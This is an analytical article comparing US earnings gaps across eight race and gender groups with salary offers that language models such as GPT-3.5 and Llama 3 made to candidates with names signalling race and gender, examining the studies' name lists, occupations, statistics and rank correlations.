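*Privilege and Hindrance on the U.S. Earnings Distribution by Gender and Race/Ethnicity* (Alonso-Villar and del Rio, 2021) provides the most useful estimates for all eight groups. It compares average hourly wages using ACS data on about 6.7 million workers from 2015 to 2019. Its White group excludes Hispanic people, and its Asian group includes Pacific Islanders.

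The researchers used reweighting instead of a regression. They divided each group into cells of people who shared nine characteristics: education, age, years in the United States, English proficiency, region, size of metropolitan area, part-time work, children and living with a partner. They then weighted the cells so that each made up the same share of its group as it does of White men, without changing anyone's wage or occupation. For example, 24.2 percent of White men and 17.5 percent of Black women had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. If education were the only characteristic, each Black woman with that degree would get a weight of about 1.4.

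The next table shows the published results converted to percentages of White men's average wage. These percentages could be off by about a percentage point because the published figures are rounded. The raw figure for White women is inferred from the other groups' wages and their shares of the workforce.

| Group | Raw | With White men's characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 116 | 103 |
| White men | 100 | 100 |
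| Asian women | 92 | 86 |
| White women | 77 | 76 |
| Black men | 68 | 79 |
| Hispanic men | 66 | 89 |
| Black women | 62 | 70 |
| Hispanic women | 57 | 70 |

The adjustment removes about two thirds of the gap between Hispanic and White men. This is consistent with their very different schooling, since 28 percent of Hispanic men had not finished high school, compared with 6 percent of White men. The gap for White women barely changes because they already resemble White men in most of the nine characteristics. The gap for Asian women widens, which suggests that their education and location raise their average wage and partly conceal a gender gap.

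Adjusting for workers' characteristics also changes the ranking. Hispanic men move from sixth place to third, and White women drop below Black men. Asian men stay first, but by only 3 percent. Alonso-Villar and del Rio note that Asian men would rank below White men if the analysis left out partners, children and part-time work. Asian men's large lead in the ACS medians is therefore weak evidence that employers pay them more than similar White men.

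Hourly wages also understate the gap in annual earnings, because men work longer hours on average. In the Economic Policy Institute's chart *Black and Hispanic women experience the largest pay gaps*, White women's median hourly wage in 2024 was 82.9 percent of White men's. For annual earnings among full-time, year-round workers, the figure that year was 77 percent. The two figures cover different groups of workers, so hours may not explain the whole difference.

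The adjusted percentages still include the effect of occupational sorting, because occupation is not one of the nine characteristics. Alonso-Villar and del Rio used 426 occupations to calculate separately how much each group gained or lost by being concentrated in better- or worse-paid occupations, and how far its pay within occupations was above or below the occupational average.

By this method, about half of the adjusted pay gap with White men arises within occupations for White and Hispanic women, a little over 40 percent for Black women, and under 40 percent for Black men. For White and Black women, the within-occupation part equals about 13 percent of White men's average wage. These figures are approximate because each group's pay is measured in the occupations its own members hold, and women and men hold different ones.

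The same data help with the question of double jeopardy. *Returns in the Labor Market* found that Black women face an additional penalty beyond those for race and gender, while earlier research found that they earn more than the two separate penalties would predict. Alonso-Villar and del Rio's adjusted gaps, in percentage points of the average wage, are consistent with both findings:

- Black women are 11 points behind Black men and 7.4 points behind White women. Those gaps add up to 18.4 points, but Black women are 35.5 points behind White men, 17.1 more than the sum.
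- White women are 28.1 points behind White men, and Black men are 24.5 points behind them. Those gaps add up to 52.6 points, so Black women's 35.5-point gap is 17.1 less than the sum.

The same 17.1 points appear in both calculations. They look like an extra penalty if the separate gaps are measured from Black women, and like a smaller one if the gaps are measured from White men. Alonso-Villar and del Rio consider the first calculation misleading because its two steps do not form a path from Black women to White men. They are right about the arithmetic, but Black women's gap is 35.5 points in both calculations.

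Black women already had the largest adjusted hourly wage gap with White men in 1979, but it was well below the sum of the gaps for Black men and White women. EPI's *The intersection of race and gender imposes dual wage penalties* puts the gaps that year at 14.9 percent for Black men, 39.7 percent for White women and 42.5 percent for Black women.

### Pay inside particular occupations

Nghiem and colleagues list men's and women's median earnings in 16 occupations from the 2022 ACS. The average gap is 13.03 percent, regardless of who earns more. Women earn more than men in three of the occupations, and counting those gaps as negative lowers the average to about 10.9 percent in men's favor.

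| Occupation | Men | Women | Women compared with men | Share of workers who are women, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiropractors | $91,442 | $64,268 | −29.7% | 41% |
| Accountants and auditors | $91,014 | $74,083 | −18.6% | 57% |
| Lawyers | $162,510 | $134,805 | −17.0% | 40% |
| Software developers | $129,101 | $115,495 | −10.5% | 20% |
| Registered nurses | $84,879 | $77,582 | −8.6% | 87% |
| Paralegals | $55,722 | $57,420 | +3.0% | 83% |
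| Dietitians | $59,936 | $63,446 | +5.9% | 86% |
| Interior designers | $59,117 | $63,763 | +7.9% | 85% |

These raw gaps compare all the men and women in an occupation, whatever their age, experience or specialty. ACS earnings also include self-employment income, which probably matters for chiropractors and lawyers because many own a practice or a share of one. The 16 occupations are mostly professions, and the 13 percent average counts each equally regardless of size, so it is not an estimate for the whole workforce.

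The three occupations where women earn more all employ mostly women, but so does nursing, where men earn more. In a much larger analysis, *An Evaluation of the Gender Wage Gap*, a 2020 Census Bureau working paper, found that gaps tended to be larger in occupations with a higher share of women. They also tended to be larger in competitive or hazardous occupations and in those that reward long hours. The paper covered full-time, year-round workers in 316 occupations and linked survey answers to administrative records to account for work experience. Women earned 18 percent less than men overall, and the gap within occupations ranged from zero to 45 percent.

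Comparable figures for race and gender together are scarce. IWPR (2025) notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not release earnings in detailed occupations by both race and gender. Published earnings tables therefore have no figure to compare directly with a model's offer to a Black woman applying for an accounting job. Researchers can calculate such figures from individual ACS records, as Alonso-Villar and del Rio did, but in a small occupation some of the eight groups will have few members in the sample.

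Even a detailed occupation can cover very different jobs. Women working full time as retail salespersons had median weekly earnings of $765 in 2024, compared with $988 for men, according to IWPR. Some of that gap could reflect what they sell, since car dealerships and clothing stores pay differently. Broader categories combine jobs that differ even more. In the 2021 ACS data, GAO found that women working full time in health care and social assistance earned 57 cents on average for every dollar men earned. That industry includes both surgeons and home health aides, so much of its gap could come from men and women working in different occupations.

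### The dispute over adjusted gaps

In the original two-job example, the adjusted gap is zero whether members of group B prefer the lower-paid job, they lack training for the better-paid one, or employers refuse to hire them for it. In the last case, discrimination would cause the entire $18,000 gap in average pay, and adjusting for occupation would hide all of it.

Alonso-Villar and del Rio do not adjust for occupation because the job a person holds partly reflects how employers have treated that person's group. A similar objection applies to some characteristics they do adjust for. Someone may work part time because no employer offered full-time work, and unequal schools affect who gets a degree.

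The unexplained part of the gap may include legitimate differences in pay that the data do not record. For federal workers, GAO suggests that it could reflect experience outside the government, individual choices or discrimination. Other surveys lack details such as the prestige of a worker's college. Researchers can sometimes test whether a missing detail matters. When Alonso-Villar and del Rio separated science and engineering degrees from others, their results did not change.

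Missing details can also make an adjusted gap too small. If the women in an occupation are better qualified than the men in some way that the survey does not record, equal pay for equal qualifications would mean higher average pay for the women, so an adjusted gap of zero would hide unequal treatment. The effect of discrimination on pay could therefore be larger or smaller than the adjusted gap.

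Which objection matters more depends on the question. Estimates of the total cost of discrimination have to consider how people came to hold their jobs. That matters less for a comparison with AI salary offers, because the prompt already specifies the job. Unrecorded differences are still a problem for that comparison, because two accountants of the same age with the same degree can differ in many other ways that affect pay, while the candidates in a matched audit differ only in what signals their race or gender.

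Surveys also measure pay at a later point than salary offers do. They cover people already in a job, whose pay reflects past raises, promotions and career breaks. An offer comes before any of these have happened at the new employer. Even if employers made equal starting offers to men and women, a gap could develop later and appear in the ACS. A model with no gap in its offers could therefore still be consistent with how employers set starting pay.

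## The 2024 experiment that set model offers beside census earnings

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* directly compares model salary offers with census earnings. Nghiem and colleagues presented the paper at a conference on language processing in November 2024. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Newer models have replaced both, so the results may not hold for models that employers could use today.

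The paper covers two tasks. In one, the models chose whom to hire from a list of names. In the other, they proposed a salary for one candidate at a time. Only the salary offers can be compared with earnings data.

### Choosing 320 names

Nghiem and colleagues varied race and gender only through first names. They used 320 names, 40 for each of the eight groups, and no surnames. They selected names by P(race | name), the share of people with a given name who belong to a given racial group. For example, if 95 of every 100 people named Latoya are Black, P(Black | Latoya) is 0.95.

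Most of the names come from a dictionary of 136,000 first names. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) describes how it was compiled from voter files in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina, where voters report their race when they register. Nghiem and colleagues kept names with at least a 0.9 probability of belonging to one racial or ethnic group and dropped those that appeared fewer than 200 times. The dictionary pools seven voter files per state, so one voter can count seven times, and 200 appearances may represent fewer than 30 people.

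These rules left too few Asian names and Hispanic men's names. The researchers filled the gaps from a list of 4,250 first names of mortgage applicants in *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018). Half of the Asian names and 10 of the 40 Hispanic men's names come from this list, and the threshold for the Asian names taken from it was lower, at 0.8. The researchers used Social Security records to assign each name a gender, counting it as female if at least half of the people registered with it were female. Some names may therefore be weak signals of gender. For example, the Asian women's list includes Jin and Han, which are also men's names.

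A name with a high P(race | name) clearly signals race but is often not typical of the group. In a sample of 20,000 mortgage applicants, Tzioumis found that most Black applicants had first names whose bearers were less than 20 percent Black. The Black candidates in the experiment have names such as Deshawn and Lakeisha, so the results can't show what the model would offer a Black applicant named Michael, whose name gives little indication of race.

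The threshold also excludes Asian Americans with common English first names, because most people with those names are White. The remaining names, such as Qiang, Rajeev and Hyun, may suggest that a candidate was born abroad, while few names on the White lists do. If a model offers Rajeev less than Todd, it may be responding to apparent immigrant status rather than race.

The Hispanic names are skewed toward Florida, which accounts for about four fifths of the Hispanic voters in the six states' files, judging by the counts that Rosenman and colleagues report. Several names on the lists, including Maykel, Yunior and Niurka, are more typical of Cuban families than of Mexican American ones, although Mexican Americans are the largest Hispanic group in the country. Rosenman and colleagues found that their surname data agreed closely with census data, but the Census Bureau has no comparable list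 of first names by race, so nobody knows how well the dictionary's first names represent the whole United States.

Names can suggest social class and age too. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) found in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs* that the age a name suggests affects the jobs models recommend. The White women's list mixes Carole and Jeanne with Madison and Kaitlyn, while many names on the Black men's list, such as Jalen and Devante, suggest someone fairly young. Averaging over 40 names removes the quirks of any single name, but it doesn't remove overall differences in age or class between the lists.

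### The jobs, the biographies and the prompts

The 28 occupations come from Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies from the web. They include accountants, nurses, lawyers, software engineers and surgeons, but also poets, rappers, DJs and yoga teachers.

In the first setting, the prompt identified the candidate only by name. It instructed the model to act as a company's hiring manager, gave the occupation, and stated that the candidate had passed an initial screening for minimum qualifications. It then asked for only an annual salary in dollars. It did not mention a location, an employer or years of experience. With 320 names, 28 occupations and two runs of each prompt, each model received 17,920 prompts.

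In the second setting, the prompt included one of 560 biographies, 20 for each occupation. Half originally described men and half women. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, replaced the names with a placeholder and changed "he" and "she" to "they". The researchers removed web links and then checked every biography by hand. One describes a dentist who trained at the University of Oklahoma and helps run its alumni association.

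The experiment paired each biography with all 320 names and ran each pairing twice in each of two models, for a total of 716,800 prompts, or 358,400 per model. This is a strong design for isolating the effect of a name, because any hint of gender in a biography, such as a mention of a women's college, would appear equally often with male and female names and could not by itself create a gap between them.

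The experiment is smaller than the number of prompts suggests. Nghiem and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the second run should mostly have repeated the first. The useful variety comes from the 40 names in each group and the 20 biographies in each occupation. Offers also tend to cluster on a few figures. When Llama 3 was given only names, its average offer to accountants was identical for six of the eight groups, which suggests that nearly every name in those groups received the same offer.

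### Comparing names within the same biography

Biographies affect offers far more than names do. For example, a model might offer a senior lawyer $100,000 when the biography has a White man's name and $98,000 when it has a White woman's, and offer a junior lawyer $60,000 and $59,000. The gap between names would average $1,500, which is easy to miss among offers that range from $59,000 to $100,000.

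To deal with this, Nghiem and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that gives each biography its own baseline. For each occupation it has roughly this form:

offer = average for White men's names + adjustment for the biography + gap for the candidate's group + remaining variation

They then divided the group's gap by the average offer to White men's names. In the example, the gap is −$1,500 and the average is $80,000, so White women's offers are 1.9 percent lower.

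Since every name appears with every biography, the estimated gap equals the difference between the two groups' average offers. The baselines leave that estimate unchanged but reduce its uncertainty, because the large differences between biographies no longer count as noise.

The regression has no similar adjustment for individual names. A model that responds oddly to one name will probably do so across many biographies, but the regression counts those responses as independent evidence. The published significance tests may therefore overstate how certain it is that the results extend to other names from the same group.

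Comparing seven groups with White men in 28 occupations takes 196 tests per model, and at the 5 percent threshold about 10 would be significant by chance if names had no effect. The paper reports 107 significant gaps for GPT-3.5 and 119 for Llama 3. Chance can't plausibly explain that many, although any single small gap could be a false positive.

### How well the offers track pay across occupations

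Nghiem and colleagues found earnings figures for 18 of the 28 occupations and compared them with the models' median offers. This helps show whether the offers were realistic before comparing them across groups. Seventeen of the figures come from the 2022 ACS, and the one for surgeons comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics because the ACS does not report medians above $250,000.

The experiment used two measures to compare offers with earnings. The correlation is 1 if offers and earnings lie exactly on an upward-sloping straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The average percentage error is the average gap between an offer and actual earnings, as a percentage of those earnings, whether the offer is too high or too low. For example, offers of $110,000 and $90,000 for two jobs that both pay $100,000 have an average error of 10 percent.

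| | Correlation with earnings | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, name only | 0.97 | 15.7% |
| GPT-3.5, with biography | 0.96 | 18.2% |
| Llama 3, name only | 0.94 | 18.1% |
| Llama 3, with biography | 0.94 | 26.0% |

Both models clearly made higher offers for occupations that pay more. But physicians and surgeons raise the correlations with census earnings considerably, because their pay is so high that any model placing them at the top will score well. For the published average offers to White men's names with biographies, the correlation across all 18 occupations is about 0.96 for both models. Without physicians and surgeons, it falls to 0.88 for GPT-3.5 and 0.85 for Llama 3.

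Offers can also be highly correlated with actual earnings yet differ from them by large dollar amounts. The next table gives the same average offers, with each one's difference from actual earnings in parentheses.

| Occupation | Median earnings, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists | $186,740 | $127,866 (−32%) | $136,500 (−27%) |
| Lawyers | $153,540 | $131,434 (−14%) | $158,606 (+3%) |
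| Software developers | $126,647 | $121,794 (−4%) | $140,150 (+11%) |
| College and university teachers | $81,492 | $116,128 (+43%) | $130,250 (+60%) |
| Registered nurses | $78,932 | $87,438 (+11%) | $97,438 (+23%) |
| Secondary school teachers | $63,636 | $63,266 (−1%) | $70,269 (+10%) |
| Photographers | $48,595 | $65,716 (+35%) | $77,812 (+60%) |
| Exercise trainers | $40,982 | $59,278 (+45%) | $65,612 (+60%) |

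Dentists earn more than four times as much as exercise trainers in the ACS, but only about twice as much in either model's offers. Some of this difference probably arises because ACS earnings include dentists' profits from their own practices. Photographers and trainers often work for themselves too, and an employer might pay them more than they typically make on their own.

These errors are many times larger than most of the gaps between names. They do not invalidate the name comparison, because an error that affects every candidate equally cancels out. For example, a model could offer all photographers 60 percent too much and still offer Todd and Latoya the same salary.

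Nghiem and colleagues report that Llama 3's average salary offers exceeded GPT-3.5's by 9.5 percent without biographies and 21.9 percent with them, but their chart shows that these figures are percentage-point differences on a scale where White men's median earnings in the ACS equal 100. Llama 3's offers were about 8 percent higher than GPT-3.5's without biographies and 15 percent higher with them.

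### What went into the eight-group comparison

To compare the models' offers with the census table, Nghiem and colleagues averaged each group's offers across all 28 occupations and expressed the result as a percentage of White men's ACS median, $68,677. For White men's names with biographies, the average offer was $97,763 from GPT-3.5 and $113,291 from Llama 3, or 142 and 165 percent of that median. The ACS medians for the eight groups span a range equal to 63 percent of White men's median, while each model's averages stay within 5 percent of one another.

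The Census Bureau table covers every occupation, from farm laborers to judges, while nearly all of the experiment's occupations are professional or artistic. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers by detailed occupation*, management, professional and related occupations employed 54.0 million of the 118.9 million full-time wage and salary workers in 2022. Their median pay was $1,465 a week, 38 percent above the median for all full-time workers, so the experiment's choice of jobs raises the level of the offers.

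The mix of jobs also affects the size of the pay gaps between groups and possibly the groups' ranking. In the experiment, every group applies for the same 28 jobs in equal numbers, so the averages are not affected by occupational sorting, which contributes to the gaps in the survey. But limiting the survey to professional jobs would not necessarily shrink every gap. Women's median pay was 74 percent of men's in management and professional occupations, compared with 83 percent among all full-time workers.

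Comparing mean offers with median earnings mainly affects the level of the figures. GPT-3.5's mean offer to White men's names across the 28 occupations is $97,763, but the median occupation's offer is only about $77,600. The choice matters little for the order of the eight groups in the survey data, because the average hourly wages that Alonso-Villar and del Rio calculated from the ACS rank them the same way as the medians do. Medians would have hidden most of the spread in the offers, however. Nghiem and colleagues used means to study the gaps because the models' median offers to men and women were almost identical.

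Each occupation counts equally in the averages, even though the country has far more nurses than surgeons. But the averages are in dollars, so well-paid occupations have more influence on the gaps. Surgeons are one of 28 occupations but account for about 13 percent of the total in both models. A 1 percent gap for surgeons changes Llama 3's overall average more than six times as much as a 1 percent gap for yoga teachers.

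This weighting can change the spread considerably. With biographies, Llama 3's average offer is about $1,245 lower for White women's names than for White men's names, if gaps that were not statistically significant count as zero. Surgeons account for 43 percent of that net difference. If each occupation's percentage gap counted equally, the overall gap would be 0.8 percent rather than 1.1 percent.

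With names alone, the surgeons' offers vary even more. Llama 3 offered surgeons with Black women's names 10.24 percent less than its average for the occupation and those with White men's names 13.29 percent more. If that average were $300,000, the gap between the two groups would be about $70,600. This would put their averages across all 28 occupations about $2,500 apart, even if the other 27 had no gap.

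The order can also depend on a single occupation. By the same calculation, Llama 3's average offers to White and Asian women's names with biographies are within about $20 of each other, but leaving out rappers puts Asian women's names about $590 ahead, the same order as in the ACS. Llama 3 offered rappers with White men's names $160,200, twice as much as GPT-3.5 did. Compared with White men's names, it offered rappers 4.5 percent more for White women's names and 5.8 percent less for Asian women's. Nghiem and colleagues had no earnings figures for 10 occupations, including rappers, so they couldn't judge whether $160,200 is a sensible offer.

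Adding biographies raised GPT-3.5's average offers by roughly a quarter and Llama 3's by about a third. One likely reason is that the biographies describe fairly accomplished people. The researchers used only biographies of 80 to 120 words, and about three quarters of the original collection are shorter. Since every name was paired with the same biographies, more impressive ones should mostly raise the overall level of offers rather than change the gaps between groups.

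The dates of the data should likewise affect mainly the level of the offers. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, before the 2022 survey began. Wages rose in between, which would tend to make the model's offers too low, but the offers were above the ACS medians for most of the 18 occupations.

The choice of names should have little influence on the overall level of offers, but it could change both the gaps between groups and their ranking. For example, if the Asian names suggest recent immigration and a model offers immigrants less, Asian candidates could rank lower than they would with names such as Kevin and Grace.

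Researchers could remove several of these mismatches by calculating each group's earnings from individual ACS records in the 17 occupations that the survey covers, then giving each occupation the same weight in the earnings data as in the model offers. The survey gaps would then no longer reflect how groups are distributed across occupations, but they would still reflect differences between workers in the same occupation.

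## Whether model offers rank the groups as the earnings data do

Comparing only the order of the groups avoids most of the problems with dollar levels. A model's offers can match the earnings data in three ways: the same group ranks highest, the same group ranks lowest, or all eight groups fall in the same order. Offers may match in one way but not the others. In the 2022 ACS, Asian men earn the most and Hispanic women the least.

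### Measuring agreement in rank

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, summarizes how closely two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of groups, *d* is the difference between a group's two ranks, and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. With eight groups, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 504. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

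The 2025 weekly earnings rank the groups as the 2022 ACS does, except that White men and Asian women trade places. Each moves by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.98. If Asian men and Hispanic women traded places instead, each would move by seven ranks, Σ*d*² would be 98, and ρ would drop to −0.17, even though the other six groups kept their ranks.

With only eight groups, chance alone can produce a fairly high correlation. Two random orders have a ρ between about −0.74 and 0.74 roughly 95 percent of the time. ρ also depends only on the order of the groups, not on the size of the differences between them, so a $20 difference between two groups' average offers counts as much as the $15,066 difference between Asian and White men's median earnings.

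The top four groups in the ACS are all Asian or White, and the bottom four are all Black or Hispanic. For comparison, a ranking that only placed the first four above the last four, with ties within each set, would have a ρ of 0.87 with the ACS order. A ranking that only placed men above women would have a ρ of 0.44. The ACS order therefore depends more on race than on gender.

### The order of the groups in the 2024 experiment

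Nghiem and colleagues published each group's average offer as a whole percentage of White men's median earnings in the ACS. The groups below are ordered by their ACS earnings.

| Group | ACS | GPT-3.5, name only | Llama 3, name only | GPT-3.5, with biography | Llama 3, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 122 | 113 | 123 | 142 | 164 |
| White men | 100 | 114 | 126 | 142 | 165 |
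| Asian women | 97 | 113 | 122 | 142 | 163 |
| White women | 79 | 113 | 121 | 141 | 163 |
| Black men | 73 | 114 | 124 | 143 | 166 |
| Hispanic men | 69 | 113 | 124 | 143 | 165 |
| Black women | 64 | 113 | 122 | 143 | 164 |
| Hispanic women | 59 | 113 | 120 | 142 | 163 |

Asian men have the highest earnings in every survey, but their names never receive the highest average offer. When the models are given only names, White men's names receive the highest average offer from Llama 3 and tie with Black men's names for the highest from GPT-3.5. When biographies are included, Black men's names receive the highest average offer from Llama 3 and tie for the highest from GPT-3.5.

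"Never" applies to the averages across 28 occupations, not to every job. With names alone, GPT-3.5 offered physicians with Asian men's names 2.4 percent more than its average for the occupation, the most of any group, but it offered pastors with those names 3.3 percent less than average, the least of any group.

Nghiem and colleagues report that Hispanic women's names always receive the lowest or second-lowest average offer, which would match the ACS. But only Llama 3 with names alone puts them clearly last. With names alone, GPT-3.5 has six groups tied at 113. With biographies, its figure for Hispanic women's names is 142, which is the second-lowest rounded figure but is also the figure for White men's names. One percentage point on this scale is about $687, more than most of the differences between groups in GPT-3.5's offers.

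The evidence for a match across the whole order is weaker still. With names alone, Llama 3's order has a ρ of 0.45 with the ACS order, which chance could easily produce. For GPT-3.5 with names alone, ρ could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.81, depending on how the tied groups actually rank. The usual pattern can also reverse within individual occupations. With only names, Llama 3 offered poets with Hispanic women's names 5.6 percent more than average, the highest of the eight groups, and poets with White men's names 3.7 percent less than average, the lowest.

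### How the occupations change the order

The next table shows a rough reconstruction of the average dollar gaps for the offers with biographies, based on the published gaps in each occupation. Nghiem and colleagues do not report these averages. The dollar gap in each occupation is the group's percentage gap times the average offer to White men's names, and the table averages these dollar gaps across occupations. The paper leaves a cell blank when a gap was not statistically significant, and the reconstruction counts those gaps as zero.

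Each AI model has three columns, which cover all 28 occupations, the 26 that remain when the occupations "rapper" and "model" are excluded, and the 18 for which the paper gives earnings data. Dollar figures are differences from the average offer to White men's names.

| Group | GPT-3.5, 28 jobs | GPT-3.5, 26 jobs | GPT-3.5, 18 jobs | Llama 3, 28 jobs | Llama 3, 26 jobs | Llama 3, 18 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
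| Asian men | −$39 | −$42 | +$32 | −$752 | −$477 | −$669 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian women | +$42 | −$253 | −$206 | −$1,266 | −$1,032 | −$1,350 |
| White women | −$669 | −$720 | −$930 | −$1,245 | −$1,650 | −$2,263 |
| Black men | +$507 | +$546 | +$586 | +$475 | +$511 | +$463 |
| Hispanic men | +$109 | +$117 | +$173 | −$129 | −$139 | −$285 |
| Black women | +$351 | +$34 | +$155 | −$485 | −$918 | −$1,434 |
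| Hispanic women | +$124 | −$235 | −$250 | −$1,023 | −$1,381 | −$1,894 |
| ρ with the ACS order | −0.69 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Across all 28 occupations, GPT-3.5's average offer was about $124 higher for Hispanic women's names than for White men's. Excluding rappers and models, it was about $235 lower than for White men's. GPT-3.5 offered rappers with Hispanic women's names 8.0 percent more than rappers with White men's names, and the gap for models was 4.9 percent. The results were similar for Black women's names (7.8 percent for rappers and 4.2 percent for models) and Asian women's names (5.4 and 5.2 percent). Offers for White women's names and the other men's names did not differ significantly from offers for White men's names in either job.

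The gaps in these two jobs outweigh a larger number of small gaps in the other direction. GPT-3.5 offered significantly lower salaries to Hispanic women's names than to White men's in 11 occupations, and significantly higher salaries in five.

The 18 occupations with earnings data are closer to the ordinary labor market because they leave out poets, DJs, comedians, rappers and models. In these jobs, Hispanic women's names rank second to last with both AI models, so the 2024 finding about Hispanic women holds up better here than in the full set.

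White women's names rank last in five of the six columns and are within about $20 of last in the sixth. Black men's names rank first in all six. In the ACS earnings data, these two groups are next to each other in the middle of the ranking.

For all 28 occupations, the reconstruction gives the same rounded percentage as the published chart in 15 of 16 cases. The exception is Hispanic women's names with GPT-3.5, where the estimate is at least $20 too high. The chart places them below Hispanic men's names, and using that order would change ρ from −0.69 to −0.64. The match confirms that the chart covers all 28 occupations, because without rappers and models, White men's names would be at 145 percent for GPT-3.5, not 142.

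The exact ranks still deserve little confidence. With GPT-3.5 and all 28 occupations, the average offers for all groups except White women are within about $550 of each other, on an overall average of nearly $98,000. There could also be small gaps where the cells are blank. A 0.3 percent gap for surgeons would change a group's average by $39, enough to swap the ranks of Asian and White men's names. All six correlations are within the range that random orders usually produce.

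### Gender comes first in a larger study

The résumé study by Keita and colleagues, published in November 2026, counts each of its 2,484 résumés equally, so its results don't depend on a few unusual occupations in the same way. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, and small models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each model played two roles: a regular recruiter working under time pressure and a senior HR expert with fairness training.

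The male versions had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715. The largest gap was for Llama as the senior HR expert, but the Native American and White versions for that combination came from a separate run with much lower salaries. Without those versions, the gap was 1.78 percent.

Keita and colleagues checked the result by analyzing the data in 48 ways, for example by dropping very high salaries. The male average stayed higher in every racial group for every model and role. When the models were given the full profile, the senior role significantly narrowed the gap only for GPT-3.5, by $321.

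They also ranked the twelve versions of each résumé by estimated salary. Across the eight combinations that did not include versions from separate runs, the six male versions had the six best average ranks, from 1.75 for Asian men to 5.25 for Native American men. The female versions ranged from 7.25 for Asian women to 11.00 for White women.

This clear split makes the gender gap look larger than it is. On a single résumé, the male version got a higher offer than the female version of the same race only 52 to 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Over 2,484 résumés, that small advantage put every male version ahead on average.

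The order by race was less consistent. Keita and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.80 for all twelve versions but only 0.52 among the male versions and 0.43 among the female ones. The average ρ between pairs of combinations was therefore about 0.77, 0.45 and 0.35, respectively. Asian versions ranked highest on average, and White and Native American versions ranked lowest.

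Some of the models barely distinguished between races. For the regular recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between races were statistically significant with GPT-3.5, but only five with Mistral and none with Llama.

The next table compares these results with the ACS by ranking the eight groups that both cover. It uses the average salaries that each model estimated in the role of a regular recruiter. The ranks and correlations are calculated from the averages that Keita and colleagues published.

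| Group | ACS | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White men | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 (tie) | 5 |
| Asian women | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| White women | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Black men | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 (tie) | 2 |
| Hispanic men | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Black women | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Hispanic women | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
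| ρ with the ACS order | | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

In the senior role, ρ is 0.48 for both GPT-3.5 and Mistral, 0.43 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for DeepSeek. Llama's senior results can't be used for this comparison because its White versions came from the separate run.

These correlations are higher than most of those from the 2024 experiment, and the same group ranks first much more often. Asian men rank first in seven of the nine usable combinations and Black men in the other two. The lowest-ranked group varies more, with Hispanic women last in four combinations, White women in four and Black women in one.

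Most of the agreement comes from gender. The median ρ across the nine combinations is 0.48, barely above the 0.44 that a ranking would get just by placing men above women. In six of the nine, all four groups of men rank above all four groups of women. In the other three, White men rank below Asian women, and in one of those they also rank below Black women.

The clearest mismatch with the ACS is in the middle of the ranking. Asian and White women earn more than Black and Hispanic men in the survey, but the models estimated higher salaries for Black and Hispanic men in all nine combinations. In the 2024 experiment, Black and Hispanic men's names also had higher average offers than Asian and White women's names in three of its four settings. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 with names alone, rounding hides most of the differences.

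*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) also finds a gender gap but does not rank the eight groups. It reports salary advice from four models in response to 80,000 queries in which only the name signaled gender. All four recommended significantly higher salary targets to candidates with male names, by 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations depending on the model.

### Wording and unrecognized groups

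In their test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues also measured how much names and descriptive wording each contributed to the men's lead. They paired each gender's name line (name, honorific and pronouns) with each set of descriptions, which split the total gap into two effects. With Mistral in the role of a regular recruiter, the male name line added $911 to the gap and the descriptions written for men added $1,904, for a total of $2,815.

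In the regular role, the male name line raised estimates by 1.2 to 1.5 percent with Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered them by 0.4 percent, which was not statistically significant. In the senior role, its only significant effect was 2.0 percent, with Llama. The male descriptions raised estimates for all four models in both roles, by 1.0 to 2.9 percent. Where the name line had a significant effect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

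If every version had the same descriptions, men might no longer rank first in GPT-4o-mini's offers. The test included only White and Black versions, so it can't establish the full order. With the other models, the male advantage would probably shrink in the regular role but not disappear.

When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary on the name only, while still supplying the whole résumé, the gender gap grew in eight of the ten combinations. It reached 4.5 percent with DeepSeek in the role of a regular recruiter. The gap may have grown partly because the instruction suggested that the name should matter.

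The race order has a different weakness, because models often failed to identify the race of the two groups that ranked lowest. They rarely identified the White versions as White, and they identified the Native American versions correctly in only 48 percent of answers. Keita and colleagues suggest that part of the order may reflect how clearly a résumé signals that the candidate belongs to a minority group, rather than which group. White women's low rank may therefore be weak evidence of how these models treat women they identify as White.

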